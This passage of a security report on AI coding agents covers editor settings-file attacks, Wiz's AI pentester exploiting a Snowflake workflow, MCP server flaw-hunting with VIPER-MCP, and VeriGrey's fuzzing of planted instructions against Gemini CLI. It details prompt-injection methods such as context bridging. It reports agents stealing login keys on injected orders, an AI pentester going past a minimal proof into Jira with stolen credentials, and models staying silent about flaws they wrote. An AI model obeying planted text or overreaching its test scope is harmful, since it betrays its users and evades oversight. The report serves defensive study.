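Marzouk then got around Microsoft's August fix. Microsoft fixed the new route as CVE-2025-64660 shortly before 27 November, according to a post from that date reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*. The Hacker News lists CVE-2025-64660 under attacks on workspace files, which can override a project's settings. Their names end in ".code-workspace" but don't have to start with a dot, so the September rule for dotfiles may not have covered them.

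Cursor's protection had a different gap. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54130 Detail* (2025), versions before 1.3.9 asked the user before editing an existing dotfile but not before creating one. If a project had no settings file, the agent could add one without asking. Cursor fixed this in August 2025 or earlier, and later received another CVE number for the workspace-file attack.

Almost a year after Embrace The Red mentioned the task file, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) reported in June that Kiro's agent could write to it, and that the editor could then run an attacker's commands when someone opened the folder. Amazon fixed the flaw in Kiro 0.11.

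Each of these fixes protects certain files from the agent. To cover the whole problem this way, a vendor has to know every file that the editor or any extension might act on, and update the list whenever someone adds a feature. Cohen and colleagues suggest recording whether the user, the original project or the agent created each file. An editor could then refuse to run anything based on the agent's changes to a file until the developer approved it, even if nobody had identified the file as dangerous.

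### Marzouk's remedies

Marzouk advises developers to use AI editors only with projects and MCP servers they trust, to monitor those servers for changes, and to look for hidden instructions in any outside material they add. These precautions reduce the risk, but a trusted project can still receive a bug report from a stranger, and few people will inspect every web page their agent reads.

Marzouk recommends that companies making AI editors give agents as little access as possible, run commands in a sandbox, and test for leaks and unwanted commands. Marzouk's broader principle, "Secure for AI", is that companies should reconsider the safety of existing features before connecting an agent to them. A company that followed it would re-examine the PHP setting, even though it had worked without trouble for years.

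In the Resilient Cyber interview, Marzouk says the most important defence is isolation in a container or virtual machine (a simulated computer). Isolating only the agent's commands still lets the editor start a harmful program on the developer's real machine. Running the whole editor inside confines that program, although it can still damage the project and steal any passwords stored with it. The schema leak also still works if the container has unrestricted internet access.

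Embrace The Red would prefer that a person approve every file change. Marzouk is more doubtful about this approach, because an agent can produce hundreds of actions and tired developers turn the prompts off. In spring 2026, GitHub (2026) made turning them off easier by letting Copilot users in VS Code choose a permission level for each session. One level bypasses approvals, and another, Autopilot, lets agents approve their own actions.

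Microsoft also changed Workspace Trust in June 2026 so that developers can browse a new folder safely before deciding whether to trust it (GitHub, 2026). But the settings attack begins later, when the agent changes files in a project that the developer already trusts.

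## Snowflake: a flaw committed with an AI fix and found by an AI pentester

A flaw at Snowflake, a cloud database company, let a stranger run commands on a machine supplied by GitHub just by opening a bug report, whereas the flaws in AI editors endangered the developer's own machine. Wiz, which Google owns, announced in August 2026 that its AI pentester, Red Agent, had found the flaw five days after it went live. Wiz initially said that an AI had written the flaw, but corrected this within hours.

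### How a bug report became a command

The flaw was in a GitHub Actions workflow, a file that tells GitHub which commands to run on a temporary machine, called a runner, when a certain event occurs. This workflow belonged to a public repository for Snowflake's .NET connector, which lets programs built on Microsoft's .NET platform use Snowflake. It ran whenever anyone opened an issue, and it held credentials for Snowflake's internal Jira, where staff track their work, presumably so it could copy new issues there.

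The old version handled issue titles safely. It stored the title in an environment variable, a named value that programs can look up, and passed it to a tool that builds structured messages (Wiz, 2026). The shell worked out which commands to run before it looked up the title, so anything a stranger wrote there remained plain text. Programmers prevent SQL injection in the same way, by keeping data separate from commands.

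The new version used a placeholder to insert the title directly into the script. GitHub fills in placeholders before it passes the script to the shell, so the shell received the script and the title as a single text, with no way to distinguish an outsider's words from the rest. The script put quotation marks around the title, but if the title contained the same mark, the quoted part ended early and the shell treated the following words as commands. The script also included a step to neutralise quotation marks, but that step was itself a command in the script, so it ran only after the shell had misread the line.

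The workflow had a condition that looked protective but could not keep strangers out. It compared the author of a pull request with the name of one particular bot, and continued if the two differed. An event about an issue contains no pull request, so GitHub compared an empty value with the bot's name, and the condition was always true. Even if the comparison had worked, it would have kept out only that bot.

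### Who wrote the flaw

Snowflake merged the change into its main code on 18 June 2026. The merged commit listed Copilot Autofix, GitHub's AI tool for proposing security fixes, as a co-author. Wiz took this to mean that the AI had written the unsafe lines.

The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz's claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026) describes how reporters at The Hacker News disproved that claim. They read the individual commits and found that Copilot's had changed a different file. The unsafe lines came from a commit that a Snowflake engineer made on 25 August 2025. Snowflake had squashed the pull request's commits into one, which kept Copilot's name. GitHub said that a human had written the faulty code.

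Wiz corrected its post the same evening. In ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*, Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, accepts that Copilot did not create the lines and says a list of co-authors is not enough to show who wrote what. In the corrected post, Wiz still says it is unclear whether the engineer's change was AI-assisted.

The companies also disagree about whether GitHub's AI checked the change. Wiz says Copilot checked it and missed the flaw, while GitHub says Copilot Autofix never reviewed it. They may be describing different products, although The Next Web concludes that one of them must be wrong. GitHub's Advanced Security scanner looks for problems, and Autofix proposes repairs for those the scanner reports. Wiz says the scanner examined the faulty file and reported nothing, in which case Autofix would have had nothing to repair.

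People also had chances to catch the flaw. GitHub published a warning about this exact pattern in July 2025, a month before the engineer's commit, and almost ten months passed before the merge. Neither company says who approved the change or how closely they read it.

### Red Agent's attack

Red Agent scanned Snowflake's repositories on GitHub and flagged the workflow because it inserted untrusted text into a script. This pattern is well known, so a conventional scanner with the right rule could also have flagged it. Red Agent then tested whether the live workflow was vulnerable.

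Red Agent used an issue title designed to make the runner send the Jira credentials to a server that Wiz controlled. The first attempt failed with a syntax error because the title made the shell ignore the rest of the line, including a closing bracket that the shell needed. Red Agent worked out the cause from the error and changed the title so that the line stayed complete. The credentials arrived within seconds. They gave read access to Jira projects for engineering, security compliance and Snowflake's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who report flaws.

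Wiz says that all this happened "without human intervention", but in the same post it writes "We crafted an issue title" and calls the failed title "Our first attempt". This could be loose wording, as it could be in Ethiack's account of the OpenClaw flaw, because companies often write "we" when they mean their software. The Next Web repeats that nobody touched a keyboard, but outsiders can't check this because the record of the workflow run is not public.

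The claim is plausible for the technical steps, since coding agents routinely correct syntax errors. A more interesting question is who decided to log in to Jira with the stolen credentials, because that decision depended on what Snowflake permitted.

Wiz found, exploited and reported the flaw on 23 June, and Snowflake restored the safe method the same day. The fix did not cancel any credentials already taken, so Snowflake also replaced the Jira token on 24 June. It then checked its logs for the five days and matched every unusual request to Wiz's addresses. Wiz says it deleted the data it had accessed. The flaw has no CVE number or CVSS score, and no released version of the connector contained it.

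### How much access a proof needs

Wiz had permission to test under Snowflake's vulnerability disclosure programme. Companies with such programmes publish rules on which systems outsiders may test and how to report flaws, and usually promise not to take legal action against anyone who follows them. Snowflake runs its programme through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with outside testers.

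Snowflake thanked Wiz for reporting the flaw responsibly, so it seems to have had no objection. However, neither company says whether the rules allowed a tester to enter an internal system with credentials found during the test.

Wiz could have stopped at several points:

1. The workflow file shows that a stranger's title becomes part of a script.
2. A harmless command, such as one that sends a random string to the tester's server, proves that a stranger can run commands on the runner.
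3. A command that checks for Jira credentials without sending them anywhere proves that an attacker could steal them.
4. Logging in proves that the credentials work and shows what they open.

The third step would have been enough for Snowflake to act, because its staff could look up the account's permissions themselves, but Wiz went on to the fourth. One argument for doing so is that security teams receive many exaggerated reports, and evidence of access to internal Jira data is hard to ignore. That evidence may even have contributed to the same-day fix.

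But the bug bounty project could have contained details of flaws that Snowflake had not yet fixed, and Snowflake had to trust Wiz to delete whatever it had read. The attack was also public, so anyone watching the repository could have copied the title before the fix, although a harmless command would have carried the same risk.

A human tester can pause after the third step and ask the owner whether to continue. If an AI pentester works unattended, someone has to set its stopping point beforehand, preferably in the software that controls its network access, because some agents have attacked systems outside their tests.

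### Coding agents copy the flaws around them

A person apparently wrote the Snowflake flaw, so it is not evidence that AI writes insecure code. Agents may even introduce some flaws less often than people do. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with those from humans. Code that could run untrusted text as a program, a flaw similar to Snowflake's, appeared in 0.2% of the agents' pull requests and 0.8% of the humans'. Passwords and keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of the agents' and 2.2% of the humans'.

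Agents are less reliable when the code they work in is already flawed. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the existing code (*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, 2026).

In one experiment, agents had to build a web application in a folder next to up to five finished ones, which they could read but did not need. The 96 tasks consisted of 24 applications, each to be built in four programming frameworks. The researchers then ran prepared attacks against each new application.

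The share of applications that both worked and resisted the attacks was on average 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbours than with no neighbours, and 4.4 points higher with secure ones. The models were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3.

The other experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. The researchers cut out code that had once contained a memory-safety flaw, which can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and asked the agent to fill the gap. In one task of each pair, similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check, and in the other it did not.

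Here the effect was much larger. All five models, which now included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did 25 to 49 points worse when the similar code was insecure, with an average drop of 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91 of 100 attempts with secure examples and in 42 with insecure ones. An agent has to read the surrounding code to fill a gap in a real project, which probably explains why the examples mattered more. The experiment had no version without similar code, so it can't separate the harm done by bad examples from the help given by good ones.

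When the researchers told agents to follow the project's style, a common request, the gap grew to between 39 and 55 points. When they warned agents about bugs in the existing code or reminded them about security in general, it shrank to between 11 and 32. In the web experiment, the warning about bugs also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code. The agents seem to have relied less on all the existing code, not just the bad parts.

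Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review the flawed C and C++ code that the models had just written, and they identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately to explain the code, they described it in 76.5% of cases as following another part of the project that had a similar flaw. But they rarely mentioned the flaw unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

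A separate review step therefore looks worthwhile. But the researchers asked only about flawed code, so it is unclear how often the same question would lead to false alarms on sound code.

The 35-point gap does not measure everyday risk. The researchers chose places where a flaw was possible and similar code existed nearby. They tested for one known flaw in each C or C++ task, and counted code as working if it compiled. No person reviewed the code before the tests, though a company might have someone do so.

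The amount of human review that AI-written code receives varies. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review, and another in which AI-generated code went through more rounds of review than human-written code. If Snowflake's unsafe workflow had stayed in place, an agent asked to write another one could have used it as a template, and a reviewer might have approved the result because it matched the existing file.

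### Patches that stop only the known attack

The password manager company 1Password tested whether AI can fix flaws, not just find them, using six recently disclosed flaws in Linux, Chrome, Exim, ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. Each fix involved several files, functions or code paths. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet describe how Codex with ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to write patches under three arrangements. In one, the agent had a single attempt, and in another it could test its patch and try again.

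The researchers also wrote nine prompts for each flaw, some with wrong information about its cause or the right fix. Twenty attempts at every combination produced 6,480 patches. They excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of the remaining patches fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed something else, for instance by rejecting valid input, and 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. The 26% average includes the misleading prompts, but even with carefully checked guidance, only 31% were clean.

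More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile. For example, Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, passed user input to a component that could run it as code. Both models often tried to neutralise dangerous characters in the input, when the proper fix was to replace the component with a restricted one. Snowflake's engineer had taken a similar approach with quotation marks.

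These percentages are less exact than they look. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, and the researchers averaged the grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, points out problems that the paper itself records. The automatic grades agreed with the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, the graders caught a known bug in only 24 of the 248 patches that contained it. They graded against the official fix, which had contained the same bug until the maintainers corrected it.

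That also means the experts' first fix was wrong. The paper has no comparison group of human programmers, so it can't show that people would have done better. 1Password later added that, according to feedback it received, its settings and cost limits may have made the models perform worse.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, avoided the problem of model judges by running the patched programs. They used 213 flaws from 32 C and C++ projects. To prevent models from simply remembering the historical fixes, they moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and altered the code around it. They tried the original attack, then variants of it, and finally ordinary inputs and the project's own tests, to see whether the program still behaved correctly. The table shows the share of tasks in which a patch passed each stage as well as the ones before it:

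| Agent | Original attack | Variants | Normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |

A developer who only repeated the original attack would therefore have accepted nearly every patch, including about 40% that were wrong. The tasks were harder than average because the researchers chose flaws whose cause was not where the program crashed. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task barely helped.

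An older benchmark includes an example of an incomplete fix in mruby, a program that translates Ruby code into simple instructions and then runs them. The translator sometimes packed a function's inputs incorrectly, and the program crashed later when it tried to read them. An agent added a check at the point of the crash. This stopped the reported attack, but the translator still made the same mistake, and a similar function could still read the wrong memory.

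The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) cites more encouraging results. A system called PatchAgent repaired over 90% of 178 real flaws, and in one benchmark leading agents were better at patching flaws than at exploiting them. But according to Shen and colleagues, the PatchAgent evaluation checked repairs using only the original attack and the project's tests. Its result is close to the first column of the table, so the two studies do not really conflict.

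### Why a fix is harder to check than a find

An AI pentester can prove that a flaw exists by exploiting it once, but testing usually cannot prove that a fix is correct. The fix has to stop every attack that uses the flaw without breaking legitimate uses, and most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all.

When an automatic finder is connected to an automatic fixer, the finder's mistakes also reach the fixer. In 1Password's test, as flyingpenguin notes, the share of patches that closed the flaw fell from 65.0% with correct guidance to 15.2% with confident but wrong guidance. An AI pentester can demonstrate a real flaw but misunderstand its cause, and its report would then mislead the fixing agent. Even an accurate report usually describes one route to the flaw, and the models tended to close that route and overlook others.

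Snowflake's flaw was unusually easy to repair because the project's history already contained a safe version, which an agent could probably have restored. But an agent that saw only the title Wiz used to exploit the flaw might instead have improved the handling of quotation marks, and a retest with the same title would have passed. Replacing the token and checking the logs also required access to systems outside the repository.

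In response to 1Password's results, Anthropic recommended running patches to check them and, for now, keeping experts in the software as the final reviewers. Each attempt in 1Password's test cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, not including the time an expert would need to confirm that the patch was right.

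## Searching the tool servers that coding agents connect to

Snowflake's workflow pasted a stranger's issue title into a shell command. Many MCP servers, the programs that give coding agents extra tools, contain the same mistake, except that the stranger's text reaches the command through a language model. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, first published in May 2026) describes a system that searches the source code of these servers for such flaws and then tries to make an agent trigger each one.

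### Following input to a dangerous operation

Taint analysis tracks untrusted input through a program. It starts at a source, where a value an outsider could control enters the program. That value is tainted, and so is anything the program builds from it. The analysis also needs a list of dangerous operations, called sinks, such as running a shell command or opening a file. It reports any path by which a tainted value can reach a sink without the program cleaning it first. Taint analysis is a form of the data-flow analysis that depthfirst used on OpenClaw.

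Suppose an invented MCP server has a tool that lists recent changes on a Git branch:

1. The tool receives a branch name from the agent. This is the source.
2. It inserts the name into a line of text that forms a Git command.
3. It hands the line to the shell. This is the sink.

As with Snowflake's issue titles, a branch name that contains certain special characters can end the shell command early and start a second one. The analysis only has to establish that the branch name reaches the shell unsanitized, without having to find a name that exploits the flaw.

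The developer could restrict the name to letters, digits and a few harmless symbols. A better repair is to start Git directly, without a shell, and pass the name as a separate argument, so that no character in it can begin a new command. Even then, Git may read an argument that starts with a dash as an option. Anthropic's official Git server had this flaw. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains that the server's tool for comparing versions passed its input to Git unchecked. One of Git's options writes the result to a file, so an attacker could overwrite files on the developer's machine.

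Cleaning can also look adequate when it isn't. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a text-editing server that inserted a file path into a shell command after checking only that the path was absolute (written out in full from the top of the disk). An absolute path can still contain special characters, so the check did not make the command safe.

### When the caller is a language model

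A tester can send a dangerous value straight to an ordinary website's server, but an attacker using a coding agent has to write text that makes the model choose the right tool and copy the value into the right argument. The model might pick a different tool, tidy up an odd-looking branch name or refuse, so an attack might not work even if the code has a path for the dangerous value to follow.

Prompting the agent without reading the server's code can also miss flaws. One of the 16 tools in Bytebot, a popular open-source agent that operates a computer, writes files. Its description doesn't suggest that the server inserts the file's path into shell commands. VIPER-MCP found this flaw in the code, then found a request that made an agent supply a harmful path, causing commands to run with full administrator rights inside Bytebot's container.

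### From a candidate path to an exploit

VIPER-MCP starts with CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis tool, and its own rules for three kinds of flaw. In command injection, an attacker's input reaches a shell. In path traversal, the input gives the attacker access to files outside the intended folder. In server-side request forgery, the input makes the server contact an address the attacker chooses, such as one on a private network.

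CodeQL reports the file and line of each suspicious path, but not which of the server's tools leads there. A second pass finds the smallest function containing that line, then checks the path again. This gives the system a named tool, a type of flaw and a place in the code to target.

A language model then writes four requests for each target: a short order, a request to verify something, a problem to diagnose, and a task presented as part of a routine workflow. Each request goes to a test agent connected to a local copy of the server. Monitoring code records what reaches the dangerous functions, so the system does not have to rely on the agent's own report of what it did.

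Another model gives each attempt two scores from 0 to 10, one for whether the agent chose the right tool and one for how far the dangerous value got toward the sink. If the agent chose the wrong tool, the system rewords the request. If it chose the right one but the value never reached the sink, the system changes only the value. The system keeps the best of the four versions for later rounds.

This feedback greatly improves the results. The full system triggered a flaw in 120 of 130 servers with known flaws. That number fell to 77 when the system chose at random which requests to develop further, and to 85 without the second pass over the code.

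Finally, a validator checks how far each attempt got. In the 130-server tests, an attempt counted as successful if the attacker's value reached the dangerous function. In their search for new flaws, Sun and colleagues also required a visible effect, such as a new file.

### 106 new flaws

The researchers found 47,647 public MCP server projects on GitHub and scanned the 39,884 written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had received CVE numbers by the time they wrote the paper. In a separate sample of 500 servers, the whole process took about 15 minutes per server on average, including less than a minute and a half for the code analysis.

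They do not say how many candidate paths they had to test to confirm those 106 flaws. Hou and colleagues give such figures for their own tool, MCP-BiFlow, which people checked by reading the code:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects scanned | 15,452 |
| Groups of similar candidate paths | 549, in 424 servers |
| Reportable after the first review | 278 |
| Confirmed after a stricter final review | 118, in 87 servers |

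The first review rejected 216 groups and left 55 undecided. In 122 of the rejected groups, the outsider's input did not really control where a request went. In another 53, the destination was fixed or came from the server's configuration, and in 21, the program's own checks made the shell command safe. Most candidates therefore failed for reasons that a person can see in the code but that are hard to judge automatically.

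The two scans suggest that few servers have a confirmed flaw of this kind. MCP-BiFlow found one in about 0.6% of projects, and VIPER-MCP found roughly one flaw per 376 projects. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) summarises an earlier scan of 1,899 servers that reported general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them, but that scan analysed code without exploiting anything. VIPER-MCP's stricter standard also leaves out real flaws, such as those in servers that cannot start without an outside service.

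Each of the 106 exploits proves that an agent can reach the flaw, but not that a stranger's text could make it do so. The test agent treated each request as coming from its user. A real attacker would usually have to plant the request in a document or bug report, where models are more likely to ignore instructions.

### Comparison with other tools

Sun and colleagues compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners on the 130 vulnerable servers and on 130 others that two experts had judged free of such flaws. All three used GPT-5.4:

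| Tool | Vulnerable servers detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 of 130 | 6 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 | 56 of 130 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 35 of 130 | 32 of 130 |

The test favours VIPER-MCP, because it had discovered 67 of the vulnerable servers itself. Even so, it must have detected at least 53 of the other 63, or 84%, well ahead of the other tools. The tools also do different jobs. MCPSafetyScanner probes a running server without studying its code, and Cisco's scanner relies mainly on tool descriptions and settings, so neither can easily find a mistake inside a function.

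In all six false positives, VIPER-MCP correctly showed that an agent could run commands or change files directly, but the servers were designed to allow this. At the same false positive rate of 4.6%, a scan of nearly 40,000 servers would produce about 1,800 false reports.

General-purpose code scanners did poorly in the tests by Hou and colleagues. With its default rules, CodeQL found one of 32 known MCP flaws, while MCP-BiFlow found 30. The default rules did not mark the arguments of an MCP tool as untrusted input, so CodeQL had no input to trace through the code. The engine was probably not the main problem, since VIPER-MCP is also built on CodeQL.

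### The choice of model

Sun and colleagues also tried five smaller or older models in two roles. One model wrote and judged the requests, and another acted as the agent under attack. The table shows how many of the 130 servers the system triggered with each model in the first role. The range covers all five choices of agent:

| Model writing and judging requests | Servers triggered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83–88 |
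| Llama-3.3-70B | 70–80 |
| GLM-4-32B | 71–75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20–29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0–2 |

The choice of attacking model mattered far more than the choice of agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored low as the attacking model because it refused to write the requests. As the agent, it often carried out an attack when the request looked like routine work, and it triggered flaws in 83 servers when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the requests.

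None of the five is a leading model today. A stronger attacker would probably find better requests, as the 120 detections with GPT-5.4 suggest, but a newer agent might be harder to fool.

### Security guidance in tool descriptions

A model chooses tools and fills in their arguments based partly on each tool's description. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (July 2026), Shi, Fu and colleagues collected 1,856 descriptions from 100 popular servers and found that only 7% contained any security guidance. They propose adding such guidance automatically.

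The SpellSmith system reads a tool's description and argument list, but not its code, and estimates what could go wrong. It then adds a note on what the tool can do, which arguments an outsider might control, and which requests the model should refuse. For the invented branch tool, the note might include an instruction to reject any branch name containing shell characters. In a separate reflection step, the model reviews the planned call before sending it.

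The researchers tested this on GPT-4o with 792 attack prompts based on real MCP flaws. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Tool description | No reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the likely flaw | 6.69% | 0.04% |

The improvement is large, but reflection with the original descriptions already stopped most attacks. Oddly, warning the model about the wrong flaw (third row) worked better than a general warning, and nearly as well as a warning about the right one. The notes may simply make the model more suspicious of everything, in which case it might also refuse legitimate work. The researchers report no test with harmless requests. They also used an old model, GPT-4o, and did not adapt the attack prompts to the defence, as a determined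 attacker would.

Even if the guidance worked much better, the server would still need a repair because its code stays the same. The guidance protects the server only when a model reads and follows it. Another program can call the tool without reading the description, and a model can misjudge an unusual value. Never passing the branch name to a shell prevents the shell from misinterpreting it, whatever the name contains.

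Guidance could still be useful while developers wait for a fix. Shi and colleagues studied 53 flaws in MCP servers and found that fixes took 37 days on average and changed about 204 lines of code. Four of the 41 fixes they examined left the flaw exploitable. In one case they discuss, the developers of a server that converts web pages to text tried to block private network addresses, but a user said attackers could still get around the check.

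### Flaws outside the path

VIPER-MCP's three categories cover much of the known danger. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) validated 24 published MCP flaws and found that most were critical or high in severity, with command injection and path traversal among the most common types. But ten of the 53 flaws that Shi and colleagues studied (19%) were not taint-style, and six of those ten involved unauthorised access.

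A tool might delete a project when given its number. The server might check that the input is a number and build the database command safely, but never check whether the user owns the project. Taint analysis would miss this flaw, just as depthfirst's system missed the lack of an origin check in OpenClaw.

What a search can find also depends on which inputs it treats as untrusted. VIPER-MCP treats only a tool's arguments as untrusted. Hou and colleagues found a server that downloaded security reports from a website and ran part of each reply as code to read it, so whoever controlled the reply could run commands even if the agent supplied a harmless argument. MCP-BiFlow also treats material that the server fetches as untrusted, and tracks whether the server returns it to the agent, since hostile text can reach a model through a server that works correctly.

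A server's permissions often depend on how someone installs it, which the source code may not show. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live servers on the internet in July and found that 380 lacked OAuth, a standard way to control access. Some of these used other kinds of login, so not all were open to everyone. Across a wider set of 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls. Many of the servers may have been short-lived experiments, since about 42% of those online in one scan were gone three days later. Most MCP servers on a developer's own machine are not reachable from the internet, but a team that puts one online without a login lets strangers call the server's tools directly.

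Testing one server at a time also misses harm that arises between servers. Cyata's researchers found that Anthropic's Git server could create a repository in any folder. Anthropic's separate Filesystem server could write files, as intended. A hijacked agent could use the first to create a repository and the second to write Git settings that named a command. When the agent next asked the Git server to add a file, Git ran the command. (Git hooks, which Novee used against Cursor, did not work here because the Filesystem server could not mark a file as executable.)

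Anthropic classed Cyata's first report, which covered only the Git server, as informative, but reopened it after Cyata demonstrated the combination. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, records that Anthropic removed the tool for creating repositories in version 2025.9.25. Version 2025.12.18 fixed the other flaws, according to The Hacker News (2026), so developers need that version or later.

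Hou and colleagues later tested MCP-BiFlow on the Git server's three flaws, and it detected all of them. But it could not have found the combined attack, because it analyses each server separately. Even with the tool removed, the two servers might still produce the same result while each works as designed, if the Filesystem server can change an existing repository's settings.

Data theft can also combine several tools that are harmless on their own. One reads outside text, which may contain planted instructions, another reads private data, and a third sends data out. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found at least one such tool in 370 of 1,360 servers, but only two servers had all three kinds. A scanner that examined each server alone could therefore find the complete chain in only those two, but a developer might assemble it by installing two or three ordinary servers. *Trivial Trojans*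 (2025) demonstrates a related attack in which a malicious weather server gets the assistant to fetch data from a banking server. It notes that users have no immediate way to set boundaries between servers, so the simplest precaution is to avoid connecting a server that holds private data in the same session as one that can send it out.

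## Testing whether a coding agent obeys planted instructions

VIPER-MCP's tests did not show whether an agent would obey the same requests if a stranger had planted them in something it read. Reading the agent's code will not show this either, so a tester has to plant instructions, run the agent many times and count how often it obeys. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates this work and reports a trial on Google's Gemini CLI.

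### Fuzzing with feedback

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on large numbers of slightly altered inputs. A fuzzer for an image viewer might start with a valid picture, change a few bytes, open the result, and repeat until the viewer crashes. A black-box fuzzer receives only the outcome of each run, so it can't distinguish a change that almost caused a crash from one that had no effect.

Grey-box fuzzing uses a little information from inside the program. The tester inserts code that records which branches each input makes the program take. When an altered input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further, so the inputs gradually reach deeper into the program. OSS-Fuzz, a testing service for open-source software, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects.

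Branches are a poor guide to what an agent is doing. An agent runs the same code to read a harmless file as to read a private key, since the model chooses the file. Zhang and colleagues therefore record the agent's tool calls: which tools it used, with which inputs and in what order. The search works as follows:

1. The tester picks an ordinary task for the agent and a list of harmful goals.
2. VeriGrey writes a first planted text for each goal from a standard template and runs the agent with that text in place.
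3. It records the tool calls and checks whether the agent reached the goal.
4. If the sequence of calls is new, it keeps the text for further changes.
5. A language model rewrites the text, using the record to work out why it failed.

A text is rewritten once for each kind of new behavior it produced: the agent used a tool it had not used before, moved from one tool to another in a new way, or followed a new overall sequence of tools.

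The record of the agent's calls shows how an attack failed, which a simple pass or fail would not. Suppose the goal is to send a private file to an outside server. If the agent made only the calls needed for the user's task, it ignored the planted text, and the rewriting model has to make the text more convincing. If the agent opened the private file but failed to send it, the text was convincing enough but needs clearer directions.

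VeriGrey makes a planted text convincing by presenting the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's own task, which Zhang and colleagues call context bridging. Models have learned to distrust instructions unrelated to the user's request, and context bridging makes the harmful instruction look related.

The researchers measured how much each part contributed on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. With GPT-4.1, the full system achieved 70.7% of the harmful goals. It achieved 59.6% without feedback from tool calls (the grey-box method) and 44.0% without context bridging (the persuasive writing), so context bridging contributed more overall. On the hardest goals, though, the feedback doubled the success rate from 21.6% to 43.3%.

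### Ten harmful goals for Gemini CLI

In the trial, a user asked Gemini CLI to fix a real bug in Django, a widely used web framework, and then check the repair with a security scanner. The scanner was on an MCP server that the attacker controlled, and it returned planted text instead of scan results. Gemini CLI used its default mix of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. The researchers ran it in a container and let it take any action without approval.

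The test used ten harmful goals. The five easy ones included sending a secret file to a web address and planting false information in the agent's memory. The five hard ones involved reaching outside the project folder, such as stealing login keys from the user's home folder. The hard goals were possible because Gemini CLI confined many of its tools to the project folder but did not confine its command line. Each method had 50 runs on the easy goals and 50 on the hard ones, an average of ten per goal.

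| Method | Easy goals reached | Hard goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box fuzzing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| VeriGrey | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Black-box fuzzing, tool filter on | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| VeriGrey, tool filter on | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

(The tool filter is a defence in which the model lists the tools a task needs before it starts, and the agent can then use no others.)

The theft of the login keys shows how the feedback helped. VeriGrey twice got the agent to attempt the theft, but the agent's commands failed. The agent tried a new command each time, and eventually one worked.

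VeriGrey missed only one goal, which was to install a scheduled job that would repeatedly download and run an attacker's program. The container lacked the scheduling software, and the agent never installed it. In one run, however, the agent downloaded the program and ran it once, which is remote code execution, although the goal still counts as a failure in the trial.

The comparison rests on only three goals where the two methods differed, all in VeriGrey's favour. If the methods were equally good, VeriGrey would win all three by chance one time in eight. Black-box fuzzing also reached a goal with the filter on that it had missed with the filter off, which suggests that chance played a part. Zhang and colleagues built the black-box tool themselves because the code for the published system that inspired it was unavailable. The AgentDojo results are firmer. Across 97 user tasks, VeriGrey beat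 black-box fuzzing by 11 to 33 percentage points with each of three models.

### Attacks that do not adapt

Earlier tests mostly used a fixed set of attacks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, ran each test in their rule-file experiment on Cursor and GitHub Copilot only once, with automatic approval turned on. An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command that resembled the intended one, even if it did not finish the job. (In a manual check, about 90% of the successes did finish it.)

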